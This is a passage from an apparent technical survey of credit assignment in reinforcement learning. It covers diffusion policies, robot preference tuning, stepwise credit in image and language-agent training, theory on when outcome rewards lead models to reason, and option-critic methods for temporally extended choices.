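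Random credit of the same size did worse than DPPO, so the improvement depends on what the value network learned. The result in the last row is more surprising, because the flattened chain is a correct description of the problem. But a value function for that chain has to predict the effects of all the random noise in later movements, and the current half-formed movement gives little information about those effects. It also has to carry rewards back over K times as many steps. Keeping the two levels separate avoids both problems and adds only 2–5% to DPPO's training time.

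### Human preferences about robot behaviour

The reward can also come from people. In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy on demonstrations and then adjusted it to new preferences. An annotator compared pairs of individual states from the policy's runs rather than whole trajectories, and 1,024 pairs were enough to train each reward model. The reward for a movement is the sum of the reward model's scores for the states it passes through.

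This gives separate credit to different movements, but all the denoising steps within a movement share the same reward.

When the robot's task was to push a T-shaped block, the annotator preferred it to stay out of one corner of the workspace. The share of runs that avoided the corner rose from 0% to 100%. Success at the original task fell from 98% to 90%, and the average run grew from 58 to 120 steps because the arm had to take another route. In a block-stacking task, a preference for centred blocks reduced the final horizontal distance between their centres from 3.9 to 0.9 cm. Success rose from 88% to 92%, since a well-centred stack also helps with the original task.

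The learned reward contained no information about the original task, so the policy could lose its ability to perform it. To limit this, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy. Unlike the reward, the penalty has a separate value for each denoising step. On the block-pushing task, the policy barely changed when the penalty was large, but when it was too small, the policy followed the preference and became much worse at pushing the block to its target.

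### Early steps in image models

Image models make it easier to measure what each denoising step contributes, because a trainer can turn a half-finished image into a guess at the finished one and score the guess. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) did this with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Starting from each intermediate image, the researchers ran five quick steps without added noise and scored the result with PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. The credit for a denoising step is its gain, the score after it minus the score before it.

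Over 256 prompts, the scores changed most in the early steps and less and less after that. Early steps settle the composition, and later ones fill in the detail. *CoCA* (Liao, Wei et al., 2025) reports the same pattern with a different reward. The predicted image's aesthetic score rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

DPPO instead gives the most credit to the last steps. This may suit a robot that already knows its task and only needs small corrections, but no fixed weighting is likely to suit every case. When Liao and colleagues gave early steps more weight in an image model, a small increase helped slightly and a large one did worse.

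Liao and colleagues got better results by dividing the final reward according to how much closer each step brought the image to its finished form. The pattern varied considerably between prompts, and the method was 25–100% more sample-efficient than uniform credit. They state that this way of dividing the reward does not measure cause and effect. A step can bring an image closer to its final form without making it better.

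Savani and colleagues object that uniform credit rewards early mistakes that later steps correct. As with step 2 in the robot example, this problem averages out over many trajectories, but generating and scoring the extra trajectories can still slow training. Their method raised rewards faster than uniform credit in all four settings they tested and finished clearly higher in three. On GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right arrangement, their method scored 0.71 and uniform credit scored 0.68 with standard sampling settings. Both scored 0.60 with a simpler sampling setting.

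These gains differ slightly from the advantages in *DIA* because each score is for one guess, not an average over all the ways the model might finish. Without that average, later changes aren't guaranteed to average zero. A step that lowers the current score but makes a bigger improvement possible later gets a penalty, so the expected gradient can differ from the true one. Savani and colleagues tried giving earlier steps some credit for later gains, but the simple version without that credit worked best.

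### Crediting the whole chain or only its end

If all the reward arrives at the last denoising step, a trainer could update only that step. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *dVLA-RL* on a robot policy that writes its movements as tokens. The policy starts with a row of blanks and fills some in at each denoising step. The reward is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise.

The main method sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens the policy filled in along the way and gives them the same advantage. It leaves out the choice of which blanks to fill on each pass, because that choice involves sorting and including it would make the gradients very noisy. The comparison version uses the same model and reward, but only the log-probabilities from the last pass.

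Wu and colleagues tested both versions, each with two and with four passes, on two sets of tasks from LIBERO, a robot benchmark. Crediting the whole chain gave steadier progress and higher final success. Crediting only the last pass helped at first, but success later became unstable, levelled off or fell, depending on the setting. This is probably because tokens from earlier passes are also part of the movement but get no direct credit.

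With the whole chain, average success rose from 88.1% to 99.7% on LIBERO and from 61.4% to 92.0% on eight two-armed tasks from a harder benchmark. These are the best rates during training, so they probably overstate typical performance.

Wu and colleagues also argue against valuing each denoising step separately. They say a half-filled row of tokens has little meaning of its own and gets no feedback from the environment. But the obstacle experiment in *DIA* suggests that half-formed movements can contain useful information about the route, even though only the finished movement reaches the environment. Chain length may explain the disagreement. The token policy takes one to four passes, while the policies with stepwise credit had five or ten trainable steps, so their steps had more room to differ. Neither group tested its method on the other's kind of policy.

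### Tokens, segments and turns

Language agents have a similar structure, with tokens inside turns and turns inside a trajectory. The proof for stepwise credit assumes that once an action is chosen, the steps that led to it cannot affect anything later. This holds for a diffusion policy, which discards the intermediate versions of each action, but often fails for a language agent, because its reasoning stays in its context. A thought at turn 3 can change what happens at turn 20 even if it didn't change the command at turn 3. The value of a turn therefore has to account for all the text it leaves in the context, including the reasoning.

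Zhang sorts methods partly by the size of the unit that gets credit. The smallest unit is the token. VinePPO samples several continuations from a point in the response and uses their average result as the value of that point. This needs no value network, but it takes a lot of compute. Sampling eight continuations from each of 1,000 tokens would add 8,000 continuations for a single response.

A segment is a larger unit, such as setting up an equation or solving it. SPO divides the reasoning where it moves from one subproblem to another and compares trajectories that share everything up to that point. If 4 of 10 continuations succeed from just before a segment and 7 of 10 succeed from just after it, the segment gets a credit of +0.3, with a standard error of about 0.2 because the samples are so small.

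SPRO instead removes a step and measures how much the chance of a correct answer falls. Zhang reports that it trained 3.4 times as efficiently as GRPO. But if either of two calculations would be enough, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both get zero credit. SCAR addresses this with Shapley values from game theory, which average a segment's contribution over all the orders in which the segments could be added to the solution. Calculating them exactly would require testing every combination of segments, more than a million for a solution with 20, so SCAR samples some of them.

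For agents, the usual unit is the turn. Sampling continuations at every turn would mean rerunning web searches and programs, so AgentPRM trains a value network instead. After each turn, the network updates its estimate for the earlier state using its estimate for the next one:

$$V(h_t) \leftarrow V(h_t) + \alpha\,\big[r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)\big].$$

Here α sets the size of the update and $r_t$ is the turn's reward, usually zero until the end. Suppose the network estimates the chance of fixing a bug at 30% before the agent opens the right file and 60% after. With no discount, the term in brackets is +0.3. The turn's advantage is based on this difference, which also raises the earlier estimate. Over many trajectories, information about success spreads back from the last turns to the first, but so do errors in the later estimates. Zhang reports that AgentPRM was eight times as sample-efficient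 as labelling steps by sampling continuations.

SWEET-RL gives the value network information that the agent doesn't have, such as the correct answer and the rest of the trajectory. The network uses this information to score each turn, and the scores are then used for DPO-style training. The agent sees only the ordinary conversation, and the network is not needed after training. The extra information makes it easier to judge a turn that has no obvious right answer, but scoring with hindsight can be misleading. Zhang points out that a wrong tool call may have been the best choice given what the agent knew, and few methods distinguish bad decisions from missing information.

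Preference training may also assign credit more finely without a separate network. Zhang describes a theoretical result that, after DPO, the ratio of a token's probability in the trained model to its probability in the reference model estimates the token's value. ITPO adds up such changes in probability over a turn to get a reward for the turn. In tutoring and recommendation tasks, this worked about as well as a separately trained value network and used much less compute.

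### Comparing two agent trajectories turn by turn

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent's planner directly on trajectory preferences. The planner chooses a sub-goal and a tool at each turn. Other modules run the tool, check whether there is enough evidence and write the answer.

For each question, the agent makes four attempts. An attempt scores 1 if GPT-4o judges its answer correct and 0 otherwise. Up to 0.05 is then subtracted for tool calls and up to 0.05 for turns. A correct answer therefore always scores higher than a wrong one, and efficiency affects the ranking only among attempts that are all correct or all wrong. The highest-scoring attempt becomes the preferred trajectory, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected trajectory.

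So far, this is DPO on whole trajectories. The new part is to match up their turns. Each turn in the preferred trajectory goes with the most similar one in the rejected trajectory, judging by the action, the tool and the contents of the agent's memory. The matches have to keep the turns in order. If M is the set of matched pairs, and s(a) is the DPO score from the first section (β times a log-probability ratio) for a single action, the new loss is

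$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} \log \sigma\big(s(a_i^w) - s(a_j^l)\big).$$

The final method adds this to the DPO loss on whole trajectories. It also gives less weight to pairs that the planner already ranks correctly.

The table shows accuracy on two sets of search questions (Bamboogle and 2Wiki), a set of general assistant tasks (GAIA) and the 2024 AIME. Flow-GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that gives every turn in a trajectory the same advantage.

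| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 60.0% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6% | 77.2% | 33.1% | 40.0% |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 61.6% | 61.5% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| With matched turns | 76.0% | 76.0% | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| With more weight on hard pairs | 81.6% | 81.5% | 41.7% | 50.0% |

Matching turns improved the results considerably, but it is unclear whether better credit assignment was the reason. Each turn received the same label as its trajectory, without being judged individually, so a good search in a failed attempt still counted as the worse action in its pair.

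The mathematics of the loss is another reason for doubt. As in whole-trajectory DPO, σ starts at 0.5 for every pair, so all the matched turns initially get the same weight. The weights can differ later because each pair has its own σ. But Truong and colleagues report a β of 0.001. If that is the β in this loss, a pair's log-probability difference would have to change by 100 to move σ from 0.50 to 0.52. The weights may therefore have stayed nearly equal throughout, in which case the extra weighting for hard pairs would also have had little effect. Other effects of the new loss, such as the size of the updates or the omission of unmatched turns, could explain some of the gain.

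The experiment was also a limited test of long trajectories, because the agent had at most three turns per attempt in training, though it had up to ten in the evaluation. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the last improvement in that column is two more correct answers.

Truong and colleagues also prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, GRPO and whole-trajectory DPO update the model along the same differences between preferred and rejected trajectories, but weight those differences differently. In their experiments, Flow-GRPO still did much better than whole-trajectory DPO, so the weights and the choice of pairs seem to matter in practice.

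### Why credit is harder to assign for agents

A trainer can restart a maths solution fairly easily by feeding the first half back to the model and sampling new endings. An agent's task is harder to restart because its environment may have changed in the meantime. For example, a web page may have new content, a service may time out, or a user may give a different reply. Zhang shows that a fair comparison requires the trainer to restore the same state, try both the original action and an alternative, and continue under the same rules each time. The average difference in results is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. Feeding the old conversation back to the model is not enough if files, databases or login sessions have changed.

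Without this kind of restart, the text record alone may not be enough. In Zhang's example, an agent uses tool A when a hidden coin flip lands heads and tool B when it lands tails, and it always succeeds. The record would be the same whether A works every time and B only on tails, or B works every time and A only on heads. A is the better tool in the first case and B in the second.

This problem mainly affects old records, or agents whose choices depend on something missing from the text. When an agent chooses at random based only on the text it has, its choice cannot depend on a coin flip hidden in the environment. The policy gradient on fresh trajectories is therefore still correct on average, though a trainer may need a very large number of them.

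Suppose an agent succeeds about half the time. If one choice raises its chance of success by ten percentage points, about 200 trajectories with each option are needed for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the choice adds only one point, about 20,000 are needed with each option. Long tasks can contain many such small contributions. Zhang lists 3–10 reasoning steps for a grade-school maths problem, but 20 to more than 100 turns for a software-engineering task.

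The noise depends on the importance of each choice and how the choices affect one another, as well as on length. Most turns in a long task may be routine while one choice of tool decides the result, but shared credit weights them all equally. Zhang cites RAGEN, a study in which agents trained with only a final reward settled into repetitive, safe behaviour, but warns against treating this as a general law. One response, a method called CARL, concentrates credit on turns where the agent's choice was most uncertain. Uncertainty is only a rough guide to a turn's importance, since an agent can be confident about a decisive mistake or unsure about two equally good options.

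An agent's intermediate steps are also harder to check. A line of algebra is often clearly right or wrong, but the value of a search query depends on what the search returns. After the trajectory ends, HCAPO uses a language model to predict how alternative turns might have gone. This avoids rerunning the environment, but the credit depends on how well the model predicts it, and knowing the result does not distinguish a good decision from a lucky one. Zhang therefore recommends checking such estimates against real reruns from restored states.

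## When does a reward for the result teach a model to think first?

A diffusion policy always takes the number of internal steps its designers fixed in advance, but a language model can answer at once or write reasoning first. The reasoning earns no reward and changes nothing outside the model, so it is not obvious why training on results would favour it. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, worked out when such training does favour reasoning.

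### A decision process with thoughts

Their model, the thought MDP, extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of states, actions and rewards. The agent has a thought state τ as well as an environment state s, and at each step it takes one of two kinds of action:

- An environment action changes s, leaves τ alone and may earn a reward.
- A thought action changes τ, leaves s alone and earns nothing.

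The policy depends on both states, so each thought state has its own sub-policy, which is how the agent would act if it kept that thought. A thought action switches the agent from one sub-policy to another.

For a language model, the environment actions are the tokens that can affect the grade, and the thought actions are the tokens that can't. If a grader reads only the text after the reasoning block, every token in the block is a thought action. So the same line of algebra can be a thought in one set-up and part of the answer in another.

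Hanna and Corrado assume that thought actions change the thought state deterministically, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can reach a positive reward from every state. If rewards could be negative, the agent could think just to delay a loss. They also apply the same discount γ to thinking and acting, and assume the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, which suits a board game better than driving.

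### The best policy never thinks

Under these assumptions, and with γ below 1, an optimal policy takes no thought actions at all. The argument has four steps:

1. Thoughts do not affect the environment or its rewards. Whatever the agent could do after a thought, it could also do without one, if its policy attached the same actions to its current thought state. The best possible return from s is therefore the same in every thought state. Call it v*(s).
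2. The agent can reach a positive reward and never receives a negative one, so v*(s) is greater than 0.
3. A thought earns nothing and delays everything after it by one step. The best return after thinking is therefore γv*(s).
4. Since γ is below 1, γv*(s) is less than v*(s), so thinking first is always worse than acting at once.

This describes the policy at the end of perfect learning. A policy that is still learning may have good reasons to think.

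### Why learning can favour thinking anyway

Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, an idealised form of reinforcement learning that repeats two operations. It calculates the value v of every state under the current policy. Then, in every state, it switches to whichever action would be best if the current policy took over afterwards. For an environment action a and a thought action c that leads from τ to τ′, the two values to compare are

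$$q(s,\tau,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s',\tau)\big], \qquad q(s,\tau,c) = \gamma\, v(s,\tau').$$

Suppose the agent currently acts without thinking in this state. Thinking is the better choice only if γv(s, τ′) is greater than the value of every environment action, including the one the agent takes now. So v(s, τ′) must be greater than v(s, τ), which means the agent must already do better with the new thought than with the old one. The thought action only gives the agent access to this better behaviour.

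The example has ten environment states in a row, with a goal at the right-hand end and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The agent always walks left, away from the goal, in the first thought state, and always walks right in the second.

An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and starts five moves away, in the first thought state. Moving one step to the right is worth nothing, because the agent would then go back to walking left. Switching to the second thought state and walking right is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. So after one round of improvement, the agent thinks first and then walks to the goal.

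Thinking then loses its advantage, starting next to the goal, where moving right earns the reward immediately. In the following round, the agent can also move right without thinking from two moves away, since it now does so from one move away. When this change reaches the state five moves away, walking right without thinking is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and replaces thinking there. In Hanna and Corrado's own run, the agent still thought first in the states far from the goal after four rounds, but nowhere after ten. Thinking had let the agent use a good sub-policy until its default policy became as good.

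An agent that learns from samples also has to try the thought often enough to discover its benefit. Suppose the default sub-policy reaches the goal at least 1% of the time and the better one at least 20%. If the agent switches to the better one at least 10% of the time, it reaches the goal that way at least 2% of the time, and the theory gives a better guarantee on how hard the task is to explore. If it switches only 3% of the time, that figure is 0.6%, which is below the default's 1%, so the guarantee does not improve.

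### Better sub-policies in real models

Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet the main condition, that a thought raises the expected result. They gave 11 open models sums of five four-digit numbers, such as 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850. In the thinking condition, they also wrote out the partial sums, so the text ended with "20018 + 6850 =". Each condition had 1,000 prompts.

| Model | Without partial sums | With partial sums |
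|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.2% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.9% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.9% | 91.5% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 0.3% | 28.5% |

All 11 models improved greatly when the researchers gave them correct partial sums, which left only one addition to do. The experiment therefore shows how much good thoughts help these models, but not whether the models would write such thoughts themselves. It also included no reinforcement learning.

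The condition can fail at first, as it did in the Thought Preference Optimization experiments, where asking Llama to think lowered its win rate. If the model had been free to skip the thought, early training would probably have taught it to do so. Instead, every output had to include a thought, so the thoughts could improve over the course of training.

The Qwen3 experiments by Zhu and colleagues are closer to a direct test. The original 8-billion-parameter model solved 74% of their AIME problems in thinking mode and 17% without it, so it had a much better sub-policy available. A small number of attention heads, which retrieve information from earlier tokens, kept the model in no-thinking mode by attending to the empty reasoning block in the prompt. When the researchers cut off access to that block for the 5% of heads that attended to it most, the original model's activations moved 78% of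 the way to thinking mode along the direction that separates the two modes. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads moved them 3% of the way.

Training on final answers worked largely through the same heads. Copying the output of a single head from the trained model into the original reproduced 44% of the shift in activations. When Zhu and colleagues scaled up the weight changes from training, accuracy in no-thinking mode rose to 72%, but never exceeded the original model's 74% in thinking mode. One would expect this if training had mainly given the model access to a sub-policy it already had. But Qwen3 is an unusually favourable case because its developers had built in both modes.

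Hanna and Corrado also built an example outside language, on a five-by-five grid. The agent can move in four directions or output one of three letters, which have no effect on the grid. They first trained a small transformer to imitate an agent that output "A" before heading for the bottom right corner and "B" before heading for the top left. The new task, trained with reinforcement learning, was to visit the bottom right corner and then the top left, with a reward only for doing both.

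The pretrained agent that could output letters learned fastest by far. It learned to output "A", walk to the first corner, output "B" and walk to the second. Letters made up about 30% of its actions at first and settled at about 15%, or roughly two in a 14-step run. Agents without pretraining learned nothing, with or without letters, because they had no skills for the letters to trigger.

A pretrained agent without letters also learned the task, but much more slowly. Two or three moves down in a row made this agent likely to continue to the bottom right corner. These moves acted as a cue, much as the letter "A" did, but the right sequence was harder to discover than a single letter.

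### How much a thought has to improve the result

If policy iteration selects several thoughts in a row, each one must lead to a thought state with a higher value than the one before. The agent stops thinking when one more thought would not raise the value enough to make up for the delay.

For a task with a single reward for success, this gives a simple threshold. If the agent succeeds with probability p₀ when it acts at once and p₁ after k thinking steps, thinking pays when

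$$\gamma^k p_1 > p_0.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, fifty thinking steps reduce the reward to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, of its value. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time without thinking would therefore benefit from fifty steps only if they raised its success rate above 0.40/0.605, or about 66%. Ten steps would need to raise it to just over 44%. With 92 or more steps, even certain success would not make up for the discount.

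A discount of 0.99 per token would therefore make long reasoning worthless. The discount would have to be about 0.99998 for DeepSeek-R1's average of 23,000 tokens on AIME problems to break even, if those tokens raise success from 40% to 66%.

A thought may also take less time than an environment action, in which case Hanna and Corrado suggest a milder discount for thinking. If ten thoughts take as long as one action, fifty thoughts multiply the reward by 0.99⁵, so success has to rise from 40% to just over 42% for thinking to be worthwhile. *When to Plan* (2026) accounts for thinking time directly in the training of an agent that learns when to plan and when to react. Designers of language models can instead penalize thinking with a deliberation cost or a length penalty.

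The fourth step of the proof fails when γ = 1, the usual setting for training on human preferences, because the best return after a thought is then v*(s), the same as without it. Thinking does not lower the return as long as the agent eventually acts. In the ten-state example, thinking first and walking right directly would both be worth 1, so dropping the thought would not improve the policy. The theorem therefore does not predict that training without a discount will remove reasoning from a language model, even if the model no longer needs it.

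### When the answer does not fit in one pass

The first step of the proof also assumes that the policy can assign any action to any state, which a real network may be unable to do. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and some answers need more computation than one pass allows. For those answers, a transformer may have to write intermediate steps no matter how long it trains.

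In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task of this kind. The prompt lists, in any order, the links of two separate chains of n points each, and then gives a starting point. The model has to output the last point of the chain that contains the starting point, but it may output other points first. The run ends when the model outputs the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that point is the correct one and 0 otherwise.

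Suppose the links are 3→7, 5→2, 7→4 and 2→6, and the starting point is 3. The model can answer 4 immediately, or it can output 7 and then 4. The second method only requires the model to find, at each step, the link that leaves the current point and output the point at its other end. A single-layer transformer can do this almost perfectly.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of layers, there is some chain length at which no transformer with that many layers can always answer correctly in one step. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. It also covers any fixed number of intermediate steps, so the number of steps has to grow with the length of the chain.

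The proof shows only that a model that answers at once must make some errors. The minimum error rate it establishes is extremely small, so it doesn't show that answering at once is much worse. Hanna and Corrado's addition results are better evidence that intermediate steps can make a large difference in practice.

### Why easy problems matter

A model could also earn nearly full reward on the chain task by wandering back and forth. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct a transformer that mostly steps backwards along the correct chain, sometimes steps forwards, and reaches the right end after an arbitrarily long walk. The reward depends only on the final point, so it does not distinguish this walk from a direct one.

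They prove that training nevertheless leads to the direct route under certain conditions. The starting policy must step forwards more often than backwards by some fixed margin and must sometimes switch to the other chain. A fixed share of the problems in the data must start within a few steps of the end. The proof also requires all the other problems to start far from the end, but this seems to be only a technical condition, because training works without it in their experiments.

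Under these conditions, the model learns to step forwards almost every time, and the training time this takes grows with the square of the chain length. It can then solve problems longer than any it was trained on. But if every training problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the policy barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each step is correct 60% of the time, and after any wrong step the model is equally likely to succeed or fail. When the model is two steps from success, it succeeds 80% of the time after a correct first step and 50% of the time after a wrong one. Detecting this difference takes about 20 trajectories of each kind. When it is twenty steps away, a correct first step raises the chance of success by only 0.003 percentage points, because the model will almost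 certainly make a mistake later. Detecting that would take about two billion trajectories of each kind.

The rule for a correct step is the same everywhere in the chain, and the model applies it with the same weights, so what it learns near the end also works for earlier steps.

The theorems cover a simplified one-layer transformer in which only some of the weights are trained, using exact average gradients. In experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of these simplifications and trained all the weights on sampled trajectories, starting from small random values. With chains of 12 points and training problems at every distance from the end, the model solved 99.3% of test problems and took the direct route in 94.2%. When they trained it only on problems at most four steps from the end, it solved every test problem, including those that needed 11 steps, and always took the direct route.

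They also trained two ordinary language models with three billion parameters on shuffled systems of equations. Each variable was 0 or 1 and depended on up to two others. Problems were harder when the longest chain of dependencies leading to the target variable was longer. The reward was based on the final answer and the output format. The table shows accuracy on the hardest problems, level 15.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
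|---|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| All levels up to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| All levels up to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Because the answer is always 0 or 1, guessing would score about 50%, so training on the hardest problems alone taught the models almost nothing. Training on easier problems alone was enough to solve most of the hard ones. The benefit came from the easy problems themselves, not just from greater variety. With three levels in each training set, Qwen scored 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15 but only 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15. Training on very easy problems alone did not work either.

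Ran-Milo and colleagues had GPT-5.1 check 100 correct solutions to a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies. It classified 98 as using the efficient method, which traces the chain back from the target and then calculates forwards. The prompt in these experiments always started the model inside a reasoning block, so the results show what kind of reasoning training produces but don't show whether a model will reason when it could answer directly.

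### The starting policy can decide the result

In the chain task, a starting policy that favours moving forwards helps training find the right method, but a different starting policy can lead the same training to a worse one. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove this with a small example in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits, each 1 or 2. Writing 1, 1 always earns the reward. Writing 2, 2 earns it only when the prompt is 1, and any other output earns nothing.

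Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p, because the second digit must also be 1. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, because the second digit must be 2 and the prompt must be 1. Writing 1 first is better only if p is greater than one third.

A model that starts at p = 0.5 succeeds 50% of the time after a first 1 and 25% after a first 2, so training favours 1 and success eventually reaches 100%. A model that starts at p = 0.25 succeeds 25% of the time after a first 1 and 37.5% after a first 2, so training favours 2 and success gets stuck at 50%. Even unlimited samples would not prevent the second model from getting stuck, because each update correctly reinforces the choice that works better with the model's current behaviour.

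Barzilai and colleagues also prove that training finds the right sequence of steps if each correct step raises the chance of success by at least a fixed proportion throughout training. The number of updates then grows with the square of the number of steps. In some problems, such as parity, a correct step gives almost no such advantage. In parity, the model has to work out which bits in a string determine the answer. With 20 bits and a model that starts by choosing at random, the right decision about one bit multiplies the chance of success by only about 1.000002, because it helps only if all the other decisions are right too.

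Training on the right mix of problems can gradually get a model past this kind of difficulty. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed training on a mixture of short and long problems. The long ones give almost no signal at first, but they become learnable as the model gets better at shorter ones. If the problems at each level are only a few times longer than those at the level before, the model progresses fairly smoothly. If the gaps are large, it makes no visible progress on the next level for a long time and then improves suddenly. They found a similar pattern when training models to multiply numbers of different lengths. They assume in their theory that the model can already carry out each single step and only has to learn to combine them.

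How hard a problem is to learn from therefore depends on the model as well as the problem. In the simplified chain calculation, if a model gets each step right 90% of the time instead of 60%, a correct first step would raise its success rate on a twenty-step problem by almost 7 percentage points. Detecting that benefit would take about 440 trajectories of each kind, compared with two billion at 60%. Pretraining can bring a model to that point. If it doesn't, easier problems may do so during reinforcement learning.

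## Can stretches of thinking be understood as options, and what sets their length?

A model's reasoning usually continues in one direction for multiple tokens. For example, a model that starts to set up an equation usually keeps going for several sentences before it checks the result, tries something else or answers. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced a reinforcement learning theory of choices that last several steps, which they called options.

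### What an option is

An option consists of a starting set of states in which the agent can choose it, a policy that picks actions while it runs, and a stopping rule β that gives the probability that it ends in each state the agent reaches. For example, an agent could start the option "walk to the door" anywhere in a room, pick a direction at every step and stop at the doorway. When an option ends, a higher-level policy chooses the next one.

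The value of a choice now has to cover everything that happens until the option ends, plus the value of the state where it ends. If option o starts in state s and runs for k steps,

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V(s_k)\big].$$

V is the value of a state in which the agent makes a new choice. With γ = 0.9, a four-step walk to a doorway worth 10, with no reward along the way, has a value of 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6.

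Early researchers mostly wrote options by hand or built them around subgoals. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, worked out how to learn both the policies and the stopping rules from reward alone. Their derivation starts from the value of arriving in a new state s′ with option o still running:

$$U(o,s') = \big(1-\beta_o(s')\big)\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s') = Q(s',o) - \beta_o(s')\,A(s',o),$$

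where A = Q − V is the advantage of carrying on over choosing again. Suppose carrying on is worth 6 and choosing again is worth 8. With β = 0.25, arrival is worth 6.5, and every increase of 0.1 in β adds another 0.2. Averaged over the states and options the agent meets, the gradient for the stopping rule is, up to a constant factor,

$$\nabla J = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \beta_o(s')\,A(s',o)\big].$$

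Training therefore cuts an option short where switching looks better and prolongs it where switching looks worse.

Bacon and colleagues tested an agent that learned its own options in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. After 1,000 episodes they moved the goal. Averaged over 350 runs, this agent recovered faster than two agents that chose single moves. Its options tended to end near the doorways, although nobody had marked these as useful places to stop.

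### Why learned options collapse

Reward alone gives an agent no lasting reason to have long options. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) point out in *When Waiting is not an Option* that single actions are enough for an optimal policy. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) concludes from this that options trained to maximise return tend to disappear in the long run.

The stopping gradient can speed this up, depending on how V is defined. In *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), V is the expected value of a newly drawn option, which the current option can exceed. But if the agent always switches to the best option, V is the highest value available, and the current option's advantage can never be positive. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) shows that updates can then only raise the stopping probability, β. If noise in the value estimates briefly makes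 another option look better, β rises and no later update lowers it. The paper concludes that a stopping rule trained to maximise return cannot improve performance. If so, the faster recovery in the four rooms probably came from having several sub-policies to choose from rather than from learning when to leave them.

Options can also fail in the opposite way, when one option takes over the whole task. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to uneven updates. An option that happens to earn reward early gets more training, which makes it a better choice, so it is chosen and trained even more.

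Harb and colleagues' remedy is a deliberation cost, a penalty η that the agent receives whenever it switches options. They take the idea from Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, which treats the time and effort of deciding as part of the problem. In the stopping gradient, A becomes A + η. With η = 0.5, an option continues if switching would gain only 0.2, but still ends if switching would gain 2.

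Longer options spread the penalty η over more steps. An option that continues with probability κ at each step has an expected discounted duration of 1/(1 − γκ). With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, that is about 9 steps, so the penalty per step is about 0.11η, compared with η for a one-step option. Harb and colleagues report better performance and more interpretable options in Atari games with this penalty.

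η is hard to choose. If it is too small, the options still collapse, and if it is too large, the agent stays with a bad option. *Let it Cook* (2026) avoids this trade-off by putting task reward first and reducing the number of decisions only as a secondary goal. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) instead learns a separate cost for each combination of state and option.

### Lines of thought

Written reasoning is easy to describe in terms of options. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into segments that each do one job, such as proposing a hypothesis, checking a result or exploring an alternative. Words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" often mark the boundaries. Starting a segment corresponds to choosing an option, and staying with it corresponds to following the option's policy. At the end of a segment, the model either picks another line of thought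 or stops thinking and acts.

An ordinary language model has no separate stopping rule, however. It chooses the token that closes its reasoning as it chooses any other token. The advantage of that token is the success rate if the model answers now minus the expected success rate under its current policy. If these are 70% and 72%, stopping has an advantage of −0.02, so training on correctness alone discourages it, whether the extra two points take 50 tokens or 5,000. Once further thinking makes no difference to success, the advantage of stopping is zero, so training does not encourage it. Like the option-critic, this kind of training does not account for the computation used in deciding.

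Stretches of thinking differ from classical options in two ways. A classical option acts on the world, so "walk to the door" leaves the agent somewhere else, while a line of thought mostly selects what the model will do next. The second difference, described by Hanna and Corrado, is timing. An agent with options chooses one and takes its first action within a single step, while an agent that thinks needs at least one step to select a sub-policy and another to begin acting. It may need many more if it can't reach the right thought directly. If future rewards are discounted, those extra steps already work as a switching cost, and they suggest their model as an alternative to adding one by hand.

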